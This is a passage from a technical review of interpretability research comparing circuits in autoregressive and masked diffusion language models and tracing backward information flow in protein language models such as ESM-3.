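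Dream still predicts each token from the position before it, as a decoder does. *Dream 7B* (2025) explains that its developers kept this shift so that the new training would not disrupt what the weights had already learned. In "The [MASK] bird catches the worm", Dream therefore predicts "early" from position 1, "The", so information about "worm" has to travel back to that position. A researcher looking for the finished prediction would find it there rather than at the mask.

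In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared the circuits in both pairs of models. The models in each pair share an architecture, a vocabulary and starting weights. But conversion also changes the training task, the training text and the way the model generates an answer, so Kong and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the whole process. Two further models would help separate the causes: a decoder that received the same extra text but kept predicting the next word, and one that learned masked prediction with the causal mask still in place.

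### Four tasks and an entropy test

The comparison used four tasks. In the examples below, the answer is in italics.

| Task | Example | Qwen2.5 correct (%) | Dream correct (%) | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to *Mary* | 95.6 | 90.2 | 603 of 700 |
| Greater-Than | The movie came out in 1975. It became popular in *1976* | 96.2 | 91.8 | 619 of 700 |
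| Countdown | Target: 24. Numbers: 4, 6, 8. Equation: *6 * (8 - 4)* | 23.6 | 47.7 | 507 of 2,500 |
| Infilling | The chef chopped the *fresh vegetables* and added them to the boiling soup | 63.2 | 75.3 | 513 of 1,000 |

To group the tasks, Kong and colleagues measured how much later tokens reduce Dream's uncertainty about a token $x_t$:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

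The first term is the entropy of Dream's prediction given only the earlier tokens, and the second is its entropy given all the other tokens. A task is "global" if the difference is positive and "causal" otherwise. Countdown and infilling were global and the other two tasks were causal. LLaDA gave the same grouping.

In the indirect object task, the answer comes last, so there are no later tokens to help predict it. In Countdown, the later tokens are the rest of the equation, and "* (8 - 4)" is enough to determine that the first number is 6. But when Dream starts on a problem, the whole equation is still hidden. The positive difference therefore means that the parts of the answer constrain one another, and Dream might still derive them from the earlier numbers in the prompt.

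For each task and pair, the circuit analysis used 500 examples that both models had solved. This avoids comparing one model's success with the other's failure, but leaves out more than half of the roughly 1,190 Countdown problems that Dream solved. The conversion could have changed the computation most on the omitted problems.

### Comparing the strongest connections

Kong and colleagues compared pairs of inputs that had masks in the same places and differed only in the visible text, such as the reference year. They scored the connections between components with a faster approximation to path patching. This method multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the two inputs by a gradient, which estimates how much the answer's score depends on the receiving component's input. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs makes the estimate more reliable.

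They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model. LLaMA-2 has about 1.6 million connections of this kind, so two random selections of 1,000 would share fewer than one on average. Edge overlap is the number of connections that appear in both selections, divided by the number that appear in either. If the models share $s$ connections, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2000 - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{2000J}{1+J}$$

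The center of gravity is the average layer of the selected components, weighted by their scores:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

Here $A_l$ is the total score in layer $l$. A circuit with a score of 30 in layer 2 and 10 in layer 22 has its center at layer 7, even though none of its components are there.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Shared connections | Center, decoder | Center, diffusion model |
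|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
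| Infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On Countdown and infilling, the center moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. It moved slightly later on the indirect object task, and the shift on Greater-Than was in between. Kong and colleagues conclude that a converted model keeps its old circuits when they still suit the task and reorganizes them when the answer depends on constraints across the whole sequence.

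The overlap figures support this less well than the depth figures do. Qwen2.5 and Dream share more connections on infilling than on the indirect object task, although infilling is supposed to require more reorganization. The overlap also depends heavily on the choice of contrasting input. When the researchers corrupted the indirect object sentences by swapping in the other name from the same sentence, it rose from 0.193 to 0.390 (about 561 shared connections).

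The published lists of each model's top 30 connections also conflict with the overlap scores. For Countdown, Qwen2.5 and Dream share 12 of their top 30, so their overlap for the top 50 should be at least 0.136. But the reported overlap never exceeds 0.041 for any selection size from 50 to 1,000. On the indirect object task, the two lists share only three connections, so at the top of the ranking this pair shows the reverse of the reported pattern. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA fit that pattern better, with 20 in common on the indirect object task and three on Countdown. Unless the lists rank connections differently, some of these numbers must be wrong.

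The Countdown shift persisted when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts and when they kept as few as 50 connections. The infilling shift is less certain because Dream's center was at layer 3.8 in the main analysis, which used three denoising steps, but at 10.6 and 10.7 in a separate test with two and four steps. Those later values would make the shift about three layers, smaller than the one for Greater-Than.

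Even on Countdown, Dream's three top-ranked connections start in late layers, running from the feed-forward networks in layers 25, 26 and 27 straight to the output. The low average means that early layers contribute much more of the total score than they do in Qwen2.5.

### Removing the connections

Kong and colleagues used ablation to test whether some of these structures matter. On the indirect object task, removing the connections that Qwen2.5 and Dream share cut accuracy to 28.1 percent, whereas removing the same number of other connections at random left it at 92.4 percent. The shared connections are therefore important for the task, as expected given that they rank highly in both models.

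Zeroing the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model cut its Countdown accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 percent. Zeroing an equal number of random dimensions, or of components in layers 16 to 24, left it at 89.4 percent. But there is no matching test on the original decoder. Later layers build on the early ones, so zeroing early components might hurt the original decoder just as much, in which case the result would have little to do with the conversion. The starting accuracy is also puzzling, because it matches neither Dream's 47.7 percent on the full set nor its 100 percent on the shared examples, which were selected from those it solved.

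### Whether the early shift involves backward flow

Each connection in this analysis has one score for the whole sequence, with no token positions attached. A typical connection runs from head 15 in layer 0 to the feed-forward network in the same layer. An attention head that reads only later tokens could therefore get the same score as one that reads only earlier tokens, so a shift towards early layers is not itself evidence of backward flow.

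The tasks don't settle the question either. In three of them, including Countdown, everything that differs between the two inputs comes before the answer, so the difference can reach the answer by forward steps. Dream may use backward steps to make the first number in an equation fit the last, but the experiment does not test this. Infilling could test for backward steps if the researchers changed only a word after the gap, such as "soup". They changed an item in the context but do not say which side of the gap it was on.

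The generation procedure could also explain the shift towards early layers. Kong and colleagues averaged the diffusion models' scores over one denoising step for the indirect object task, two for Greater-Than, three or four for infilling, and 12 or 13 for Countdown, and the shift grows in the same order. The number of steps alone is probably not the cause, because running Greater-Than with two, four and eight steps gave gaps of 4.3, 3.8 and 3.8 layers. But tasks with more steps also have longer answers. A decoder already has the first four tokens of an equation when it predicts the fifth, while Dream starts with all 12 hidden. This difference could require different early processing regardless of which way information flows.

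### Following a fact from position to position

Experiments on factual recall do track positions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) used sentences like "Lionel Messi plays for", where the model has to supply the team. They added noise to the name's embeddings, restored the original activations at one position, and measured how much of the team's lost probability came back.

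In both Qwen2.5 and Dream, the main early site was the feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the name. In a decoder, that token is the first one that can attend to the whole name. Dream could use any token of the name, and its reliance on the last one may be partly inherited from Qwen2.5. Inheritance cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaDA, which was never a decoder, also relies on the last token.

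In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) examined what information reaches the name before this lookup. In a decoder, "Messi" cannot attend to "plays for", so the vector at "Messi" cannot depend on which fact the sentence asks about. Guo and colleagues masked the name in LLaDA and then restored the output of the first attention layer at the name's positions, which recovered 0.238 of the lost effect. They repeated this while letting the name attend to only one kind of token.

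| What the name could read in the first layer | Effect recovered | Share of the full effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The words for the relation | 0.199 | 84 |
| The tokens of the name | 0.049 | 21 |
| Each token only itself | 0.008 | 3 |
| The mask | −0.008 | 0 |

In "Lionel Messi plays for [MASK]", the relation comes after the name, so this transfer runs backward. The measurement is also an intervention, and it affects the answer. But the test set includes prompts such as "The mother tongue of ...", where some of the relation comes before the name, and the measurement combines words on both sides of the name. Repeating it with only the words after the name would show how much of the 84 percent depends on backward flow.

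Guo and colleagues also reversed the task, hiding the subject and leaving the object visible. The early lookup then took place at the object. When a sentence begins with the subject, the model uses a later word to predict an earlier one, so information has to move backward.

They tested the individual attention links only in LLaDA. In Dream, they found a similar early effect of attention at the name, in layers 0 to 5, but did not establish which words that attention drew information from. It is therefore not yet known whether a converted decoder such as Dream learns to carry information about the relation back to the name.

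### Attention floating

Decoders usually direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, looked for the equivalent in LLaDA and Dream. They averaged the attention that each position $j$ receives in a layer, over all heads and all $n$ reading positions:

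$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{i \to j}$$

A token counts as a focus of attention if its $A_j$ exceeds the average for the other tokens by a set margin. In Llama and Qwen, the focus was always the first token. The diffusion models had several weaker ones, which differed between layers and moved as the model filled in its answer. On one question, the focus in LLaDA's first layer moved from around position 17 to position 34 after step 14, and to position 46 after step 26. Dai and colleagues call this attention floating.

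Their measure exaggerates the contrast because, in a causal decoder, it favors the beginning of the text, as attention rollout does. It also combines the attention a token receives from both sides, so it does not show how much of that attention runs backward.

The floating tokens carry little meaning. Line breaks made up 61 percent of them, end-of-text markers 29 percent and mask tokens 2 percent, and most of the rest were punctuation. This resembles BERT's attention to separators, which Clark and colleagues interpreted as what a head does when its function doesn't apply. If that explanation holds here, the movement may occur simply because new line breaks and end markers appear as the model fills in its answer, and heads whose function doesn't apply attend to those instead.

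Dai and colleagues argue that floating helps the models use information from their input. They tested four models on five question-answering datasets, with and without retrieved passages, and scored them by the average of accuracy and a measure of word overlap.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (decoder) | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |
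| Qwen (decoder) | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream (diffusion) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |

The diffusion models gained more than twice as much on average, but most of that comes from LLaDA, which was not converted from Llama. In the closer comparison, Dream started lower than Qwen and gained 3.6 points more. The diffusion models were also less sensitive to where the relevant document appeared among ten, and maps of their combined attention shifted with its position.

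The only evidence linking floating to these gains is attention maps. Dai and colleagues did not test whether blocking attention to the floating tokens hurts performance more than blocking attention to an equal number of other tokens, so the floating tokens may do nothing and the gains may come from bidirectional attention instead.

### Sparse features in diffusion models

A model's vectors usually mix many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 for comparison. They covered six layers of each model, with about 16,000 features in each dictionary. For the diffusion models, they trained one version on the vectors at masked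 positions and another on the vectors at visible ones.

Many of the features had a recognizable meaning. One responded to mentions of the Internet of Things, and another to the letters "ht". To check how much information the features lose, Wang and colleagues replaced a layer's vectors with their reconstructions and measured the model's loss. This usually raised the loss in the decoders, but it sometimes lowered the loss in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA. The dictionary may discard noise that interferes with predictions, but the experiment does not identify what it removed.

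Adding a feature to the vectors can also steer what a model writes. Wang and colleagues scored this by how much more the text expressed the feature's concept, with a penalty if the text became less fluent. In layer 27, Dream scored 0.38 with the version trained on visible positions and 0.29 with the other, while Qwen2.5 scored −0.02. In layer 14, Qwen2.5 scored higher, with 0.14 against Dream's 0.01 and 0.11. The comparison favors Dream in one respect, because they could add the feature to the whole text at each of 30 denoising steps.

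Their experiment most relevant to backward flow tracked the features at a position after the model had filled in its token. They ran Dream on 800 math problems, filling in one token per step, and compared the strongest features from step to step. When Dream filled in its most confident positions first, the deep-layer features at finished positions kept changing. These features can change only because the model has filled in tokens elsewhere, and they would have stayed fixed in a causal decoder.

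But some of those tokens come earlier in the text, and Wang and colleagues averaged over all of them. Forcing Dream to write from left to right would separate the effects of earlier and later tokens, because every change at a finished token would have to come from a later one. Wang and colleagues also compared the confident orders with a random one, which produced less change and far worse answers (8 percent correct, against 56 and 59 percent). This doesn't show that the continued changes help, because a random order also makes the model commit to tokens before it has enough information.

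### Whether the computation is more spread out

Several of these studies conclude that bidirectional models distribute their computation more widely than decoders do. This could mean they use more components, positions or layers, and the evidence differs for each.

Kong and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring components in each model and passed each one's output directly to the model's output stage to see which words it favored. The logit gap is the difference between the scores of the top two words. A large gap suggests that the component specializes in one answer. The figures for the indirect object task are medians, and the others are means.

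| Model | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (decoder) | 2.12 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Dream (diffusion) | not measured | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 (decoder) | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| DiffuLLaMA (diffusion) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The diffusion model has the smaller gap in every comparison, but the large differences all involve Qwen2.5. On the last two tasks, LLaMA-2 is much closer to the diffusion models than to Qwen2.5. On infilling, however, a second measure, the entropy over each component's top ten words, is slightly lower for DiffuLLaMA than for LLaMA-2, which would make DiffuLLaMA more specialized.

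A more basic problem is that the probe can miss what a component does. Yom Din and colleagues found that BERT's output stage can decode very little from its early layers, even when the information is there. If conversion moves important components to earlier layers, their outputs will look vague under this probe however specialized they are. Some components also never favor a word directly, because they work by changing where another head attends.

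Kong and colleagues also had a language model label the early-layer neurons by the text that activated them most. LLaMA-2's labels fell mostly into a few categories, while DiffuLLaMA's were spread more evenly. But DiffuLLaMA's most common label on Countdown, an arithmetic task, was "synonyms for happiness or joy", so the labels are weak evidence, and the paper acknowledges that they are noisy.

By contrast, Mueller and colleagues had earlier found that, for agreement, masked models usually reached their largest effect with a smaller share of neurons than decoders did. A direct test would keep progressively more of the top components in each model and measure how quickly performance recovers. Kong and colleagues kept 1,000 connections in every model and did not measure how much of the task those connections could perform alone.

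The evidence for a wider spread over positions is better. When Park and Jo restored the last token of a name, they recovered much less of the answer in the diffusion models. For facts where the models started out between 40 and 50 percent confident, recovery was 35 percent in Dream compared with 77 percent in Qwen2.5, and 14 percent in LLaDA compared with 78 percent in LLaMA-3. The gap narrowed for more confident answers but never closed. Because Park and Jo compared facts at similar confidence, the gap does not simply reflect differences in how well each model knew the facts.

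Park and Jo conclude that recall in the diffusion models involves more layers and positions, but the attention mask suggests a narrower explanation. In a decoder, only the last token of "Lionel Messi" can represent the whole name. In a bidirectional model "Lionel" can represent it too, so restoring one token leaves the other corrupted. Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since restoring all of a name's tokens in layers 0 to 8 of LLaDA recovered about 94 percent of the effect. They used masks instead of noise and a different set of facts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Park and Jo's, but the results suggest that the information is spread over the name rather than the whole sentence.

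*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes the vectors it receives. In LLaDA, the vectors barely changed direction through the first 13 or so layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 from one layer to the next. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on a set of school math problems after losing six of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 kept 82 percent after losing two of its 28 layers and 42 percent after losing four. LLaDA's early layers seem to contain a lot of redundancy, but Guo and colleagues located its factual lookup there, so small changes in those layers can still matter.

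Dream did not develop this pattern. Its similarity from layer to layer closely followed that of Qwen2.5, and Goel and colleagues conclude that the influence of the starting weights persists through diffusion training. That seems at odds with the large shift on Countdown, but both measurements could be right, because Goel and colleagues averaged over whole vectors and many tokens, which could hide a change in the few connections that matter most for one task.

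## February 2026: how protein models complete repeated segments

Proteins allow a simpler test of direction than most language tasks. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 standard types. A protein language model treats each letter as a token. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that the widely used ESM-2 was trained much as BERT was, with about 15 percent of the amino acids hidden at random.

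Many proteins contain the same segment twice. If a researcher hides an amino acid in one copy, the other copy shows what it should be. When the mask is in the first copy, the answer comes later in the sequence, so the model needs backward information flow to use it. The answer comes earlier if the mask is in the second copy. The two tests are otherwise almost the same, which is hard to arrange with English sentences.

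### Doubling a protein

In 2025, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta showed that protein models detect such repeats. They took a protein domain (a section that usually folds as a unit), doubled it, and measured how well ESM-2 could predict the result. Their measure was pseudo-perplexity, which for a sequence of $L$ amino acids is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\right)$$

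where $x_{\setminus i}$ stands for all the amino acids except the one at position $i$. A model that guesses evenly among the 20 types scores 20, and a model that is always certain and right scores 1. On doubled domains ESM-2 scored about 1, and so did a version with only 8 million parameters. ProGen2-M, a causal decoder, also improved a great deal, but its perplexity did not fall all the way to 1.

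A decoder can use the first copy to predict the second, but not the reverse. If its perplexity were 16 on the first copy and 1 on the second, its perplexity over the whole sequence would be $\sqrt{16 \times 1} = 4$. The same limit would apply to a masked model that could only copy forward. Since ESM-2 scored about 1 on the whole sequence, it must have predicted the first copy with near certainty too, which it could do only by using the second. The predictions alone therefore show that ESM-2 depends on backward flow here, but not which components carry it.

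### Three kinds of repeat

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for those components in two newer masked models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). ESM-3 also learned from protein structures and descriptions of function, but the experiments gave it only the sequence. The researchers used three sets of repeats:

| Repeats | ESM-3 correct (%) | ESM-C correct (%) | Size of ESM-3's circuit (% of components) |
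|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.8 | 99.9 | about 14 |
| Identical, in natural proteins | 99.0 | 99.4 | about 14 |
| Approximate, in natural proteins | 79.0 | 79.7 | about 17 |

Each synthetic sequence has 200 random amino acids. It starts with a segment of 10 to 30 amino acids, which repeats after a gap of up to 50. Because the amino acids are random, knowledge of real proteins doesn't help. The natural repeats came from a search of 10 million proteins, which found 5,317 with identical copies and 17,939 with approximate ones. Approximate copies arise when a segment duplicates and the two versions then mutate separately. In the approximate set, up to half of the positions differ. The hidden amino acid is always the same in both copies, but it is next to a position where they differ.

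The synthetic accuracies also suggest that the models use text after the mask. A model that could not use later text would have to guess when the mask was in the first copy, and would be right about 5 percent of the time. If a fraction $f$ of the masks were in the first copy, its overall accuracy could be at most $1 - 0.95f$, so reaching 99.8 percent would require $f$ to be about 0.002 or less. Pomerants and colleagues do not report $f$, but it was presumably much higher, because they hid each eligible position in turn and their examples include masks in both copies.

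Most failures on approximate repeats involved short segments that had diverged a lot. Where 25 to 50 percent of the positions differed, ESM-3 got 45 percent right for segments of up to 10 amino acids and 96 percent for segments of 26 or more. Both models also did badly when one copy had gained or lost amino acids next to the mask (42.9 percent for ESM-3 and 48.1 percent for ESM-C), and the circuit analysis left those cases out.

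### The contrasting sequence

To find the components that use the repeat, the researchers paired each sequence with one in which they had replaced every amino acid in the intact copy. They took the replacements from BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid substitutes for another in evolution. In their example, the underscore is the mask:

| Version | Copy with the mask | Intact copy |
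|---|---|---|
| Original | RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG |
| Contrasting | RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA |

The correct letter is V. In the contrasting version, the matching letter is I, a chemically similar amino acid, and almost none of the surrounding letters still match. The researchers also made the same kind of replacement in a segment equally far away on the other side of the masked copy. This harmed the predictions much less, so the models were relying on the repeat and were not just disrupted by unusual letters nearby.

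When the mask is in the first copy, the two versions differ only after the mask, so any change in the prediction shows that information flowed backward. For the circuit analysis, Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences where the replacement changed the model's prediction, so every example with the mask in the first copy shows backward flow.

### Scoring the circuit

The researchers considered attention heads and feed-forward networks (MLPs) as candidate components. They used a gradient-based method, like the one Kong and colleagues applied to connections, to estimate how patching each component would affect the log probability of the correct amino acid. They averaged the estimates over 500 pairs, ranked the components by the size of the effect, whether positive or negative, and built progressively larger circuits from the top of the list.

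They tested each circuit by giving everything outside it the values from the contrasting sequence. If $s$ is the original sequence and $\hat{s}$ the contrasting one, the faithfulness of circuit $c$ is

$$F(c) = \frac{\bar{L}(s \to \hat{s}) - \bar{L}(\hat{s})}{\bar{L}(s) - \bar{L}(\hat{s})}$$

Here $\bar{L}(s)$ is the full model's average log probability for the right amino acid, $\bar{L}(\hat{s})$ is the average when every component has its contrasting value, and $\bar{L}(s \to \hat{s})$ is the average when only the circuit keeps its original values. Suppose these correspond to probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6. The natural logarithms are −0.105, −2.996 and −0.511, so

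$$F = \frac{-0.511 + 2.996}{-0.105 + 2.996} = \frac{2.485}{2.891} \approx 0.86$$

This circuit would just pass the researchers' 85 percent threshold, even though the probability of the right answer has fallen by a third. It would pass because a rise from 0.05 to 0.6 is much larger on a logarithmic scale than a rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

In ESM-3, the circuit for approximate repeats averaged 158 of the 1,152 attention heads and 46 of the 48 MLPs, so the 17 percent figure combines a small share of the heads with nearly all of the MLPs. Within those MLPs, however, about 3 percent of the neurons in each layer were enough to keep faithfulness at around 80 percent. For ESM-C, Pomerants and colleagues report circuits of about 25 percent on all three tasks, but their counts for approximate repeats (109 of 648 heads and 34 MLPs) come to about 21 percent.

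These findings cover only cases where the models succeed. The analysis included synthetic and identical repeats only if the model predicted every eligible position correctly, and approximate repeats only if it predicted more than 80 percent correctly. Short, divergent repeats, on which the models do worst, are therefore underrepresented.

### One circuit or three

The circuits for the three tasks overlapped heavily, and the one for approximate repeats contained most of the other two. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and divided its faithfulness on each by that of the task's own circuit. The approximate-repeat circuit scored above 1 on both kinds of exact repeat. The other two circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats.

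Scores are relative to a circuit that retains about 85 percent of the full model's performance, so a circuit can score above 1 without beating the full model. ESM-3's approximate-repeat circuit is larger than the others, and a larger circuit would tend to do better anyway. But size is an unlikely explanation, because all three circuits in ESM-C are about the same size, and again only the approximate-repeat circuit worked on the other tasks. The models seem to have a common method for repeats, plus some extra components for copies that do not match exactly.

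The choice of contrasting sequence mattered less. Shuffling the intact copy, masking it, or replacing half of it with very dissimilar amino acids produced larger circuits, but their core was mostly the same.

### Stage one: lining up the copies

Unlike the second "D" of "Mr D", a mask has no letter of its own to match, so the model has to identify the position by its neighbors. (In July 2026, Catruna and Radoi explained how the weights of small masked models do this for copying in both directions.)

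In the example above, the mask has G just before it, Y two places before it and F two places after it. The V in the other copy has the same three neighbors. If the vectors at both positions record these neighbors, a head in a later layer can match the two positions. Heads that attend at fixed offsets can supply this information. Those that attend to earlier positions bring in G and Y. Those that attend to later positions bring in F, and this transfer is backward flow over a short distance.

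Pomerants and colleagues sorted the heads that appeared in at least four of five runs into groups by their behavior:

| Group | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attend at a fixed offset | 99 | 62 |
| Attend to particular amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |

Early MLP neurons contribute too. Some respond to a single amino acid and others to a group that evolution often interchanges, such as I and V, or D, E and N. Neurons of the second kind could help align copies that have mutated, since they would respond similarly to the K and R at the start of the example. The researchers expected to find neurons like these, but they used BLOSUM62 both to build the contrasting sequences and to define many of the groups. When they used shuffled sequences instead, they recovered 73.5 percent of the neurons they had matched to such biological groups, so most of the pattern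 does not depend on building the sequences with BLOSUM62.

ESM-3 also has neurons for P and G, two amino acids that disrupt the spiral structures called helices. ESM-C has no such neurons above the researchers' cutoff, perhaps because it was never trained on protein structure.

The published list of heads complicates the idea that fixed-offset heads form a first stage. ESM-3's induction heads are in layers 23 to 42, counting from 0. Only 18 of the 99 fixed-offset heads come before layer 23, and 29 come after layer 42, too late to help any induction head find its target. Some fixed-offset heads may well prepare the alignment, but many of those in the circuit must do something else.

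### Stage two: copying the answer

The induction heads attend from the mask to the matching position in the other copy of the segment and reproduce the amino acid there. When the researchers passed each component's output directly to the model's output stage, these heads, in the middle layers, were the first to favor the right amino acid. They estimated that induction heads and MLPs had by far the largest direct effects on the output, and that the fixed-offset heads had the smallest.

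The researchers also tested how much matching context the induction heads need. Starting from identical repeats in natural proteins, they mutated more and more of the intact copy while leaving the answer unchanged. The heads' estimated contribution held steady or rose at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came at 30 to 40 percent mutated for segments of 10 amino acids, around 70 percent for segments of 20, and 75 to 80 percent for segments of 30. A head that used only one or two neighboring amino acids would probably not show so strong an effect of segment length. The result is also consistent with the models' poor accuracy on short, divergent repeats.

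The same layers contain neurons that are more active inside repeated segments. Many of these neurons lower the log probability of the correct amino acid, and their importance scores are negative on average. Mueller and colleagues had found something similar in multilingual BERT, where many neurons weakly opposed the correct verb form. The repetition neurons might keep the model from copying too confidently where two copies could have diverged, but nobody has tested this by switching them off and examining the errors. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that protein models often fall into long repetitions when they generate new sequences, and Pomerants and colleagues suggest that components like those they found could be involved.

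### Stage three: the late MLPs

In the last layers, MLPs mostly determine the final probabilities, and neurons for single amino acids become more important. The heads that attend to particular amino acids contribute less. ESM-3's final MLP slightly lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, while ESM-C's raises it.

The paper infers the order of the stages from estimates of how strongly each group of components affects the others. In ESM-3, the input strongly affects the fixed-offset heads (24.7 on the researchers' scale) but has very little effect on the induction heads (0.8). The fixed-offset heads affect the MLPs (4.2) more than they directly affect the induction heads (1.6), so much of the alignment may pass through the MLPs. In ESM-C, the input has a relatively strong direct effect on the induction heads, which fits the proposed order less well. These figures are averages over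 helpful connections only. A direct test would disable the early fixed-offset heads and check whether the induction heads lose their targets. Without that test, the three stages remain what the paper calls "a plausible computational path".

### Two diagonals in the attention map

An attention map has a row for each reading position and a column for each position it can read from. In one of the proteins, the two copies occupy positions 1 to 10 and 63 to 72. An induction head in a masked model produces two short diagonal lines. In the first, positions 1 to 10 read from positions 63 to 72, so information flows backward. In the second, positions 63 to 72 read from positions 1 to 10, so information flows forward. A causal decoder could produce only the second. Pomerants and colleagues show one head from each model that produces both diagonals.

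This clearly shows one head attending in both directions, but each prediction directly uses only one of the two diagonals, depending on where the mask is. If the mask is at position 5, the model needs the entry in row 5, column 67, where the masked position attends to position 67. The entry in row 67, column 5 brings information about the masked position to position 67, where the letter is already visible.

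### What the averages leave out

The study does not report any result separately for masks in the first copy and masks in the second. Its measures of attention combine the two directions as well. Part of the score for induction heads is the average attention between aligned positions,

$$\text{PM}_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(q,k) \in R} A_h[q,k]$$

where $A_h[q,k]$ is the attention that position $q$ gives to position $k$ in head $h$, and $R$ contains every aligned pair in both orders. (The published version also averages over sequences.) A head that gives 0.6 in both directions scores 0.6. So does a head that gives 1.0 when the first copy reads the second and 0.2 the other way around.

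The full induction score averages this attention score with a measure of copying, both of which have a maximum of 1. A head that worked in only one direction could get 0.5 for attention and 1 for copying, for an induction score of 0.75. The seven induction heads in ESM-3 averaged 0.65, so some of them could specialize in one direction. The score for fixed-offset heads measures only how consistent the offset is, so a head that always attends to the next position scores the same as one that always attends to the previous position.

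The models' behavior shows that they copy backward, but it is not known whether they use the same heads as for copying forward, or whether one direction depends more on the MLPs. The existing data could probably answer this if the researchers split their 500 pairs by mask position, found a circuit for each half, and tested each circuit on the other half.

Tracking positions would also help. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticizes the usual assumption that a component in a circuit contributes equally at every position, and proposes scoring connections at each position separately. For repeats of varying length, positions would naturally be labeled by role, such as the mask, its neighbors and the matching amino acid.

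The behavior of neuron 2850 in layer 38 of ESM-3 suggests that the model may send information backward even when the answer moves forward. The neuron responds to the amino acid in the other copy that matches the mask. When the mask is in the second copy, that amino acid is in the first, and the neuron can single it out only if information about the mask has moved backward. It separates these amino acids from others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 where chance is 0.5. If it worked only for masks in the first copy, and half the masks were in the second, the score would be about 0.75. The researchers did not remove this neuron on its own, so it is unclear whether the prediction needs the backward information.

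The study also covers only repeats with two copies, although natural proteins can have more. With three copies and a mask in the middle one, the answer would be available on both sides. Making the two outer copies disagree would show whether the model relies more on the earlier or the later copy.

### Contact prediction in two proteins

An earlier study of a different task did specify positions in its circuits. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (August 2025), Nainani, Reimer and colleagues examined how ESM-2 predicts contacts, pairs of amino acids that touch when the protein folds. They built on *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, which found that ESM-2 recovers contacts best from local windows of sequence.

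The researchers chose two proteins in which revealing a few more amino acids suddenly makes the prediction work. In the enzyme MetXA, with much of the sequence masked, revealing positions 133 and 363 raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. They used sparse autoencoders to divide ESM-2's vectors into features, then patched each feature at each position. Keeping 2,401 feature-position pairs, 0.022 percent of the total, preserved 70 percent of the score. For the second protein, TOP2, 0.015 percent was enough. These percentages are not comparable with the 17 percent for repeats, which counts whole heads and MLPs.

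Early features in these circuits respond to short patterns of amino acids, and later ones respond to particular families of protein domain. Nainani and colleagues used path patching to confirm that many of the later features depend on the earlier ones. One early feature activates two positions before the amino acid isoleucine (I). In MetXA, it activates at position 131 only when the isoleucine at position 133 is visible. The two inputs differ only at positions 133 and 363, so the information must have moved backward to position 131. Removing this feature and the others that respond directly to the newly revealed amino acids lowered the contact score by 0.086.

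That is a direct trace of a backward step within a circuit, but it covers only two positions. The 0.086 applies to the whole group of features. The autoencoders also miss part of what the model computes. In one layer of TOP2, the part they failed to reconstruct was enough alone to keep the score at 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the intact model.

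## July 2026: copying from earlier and later text

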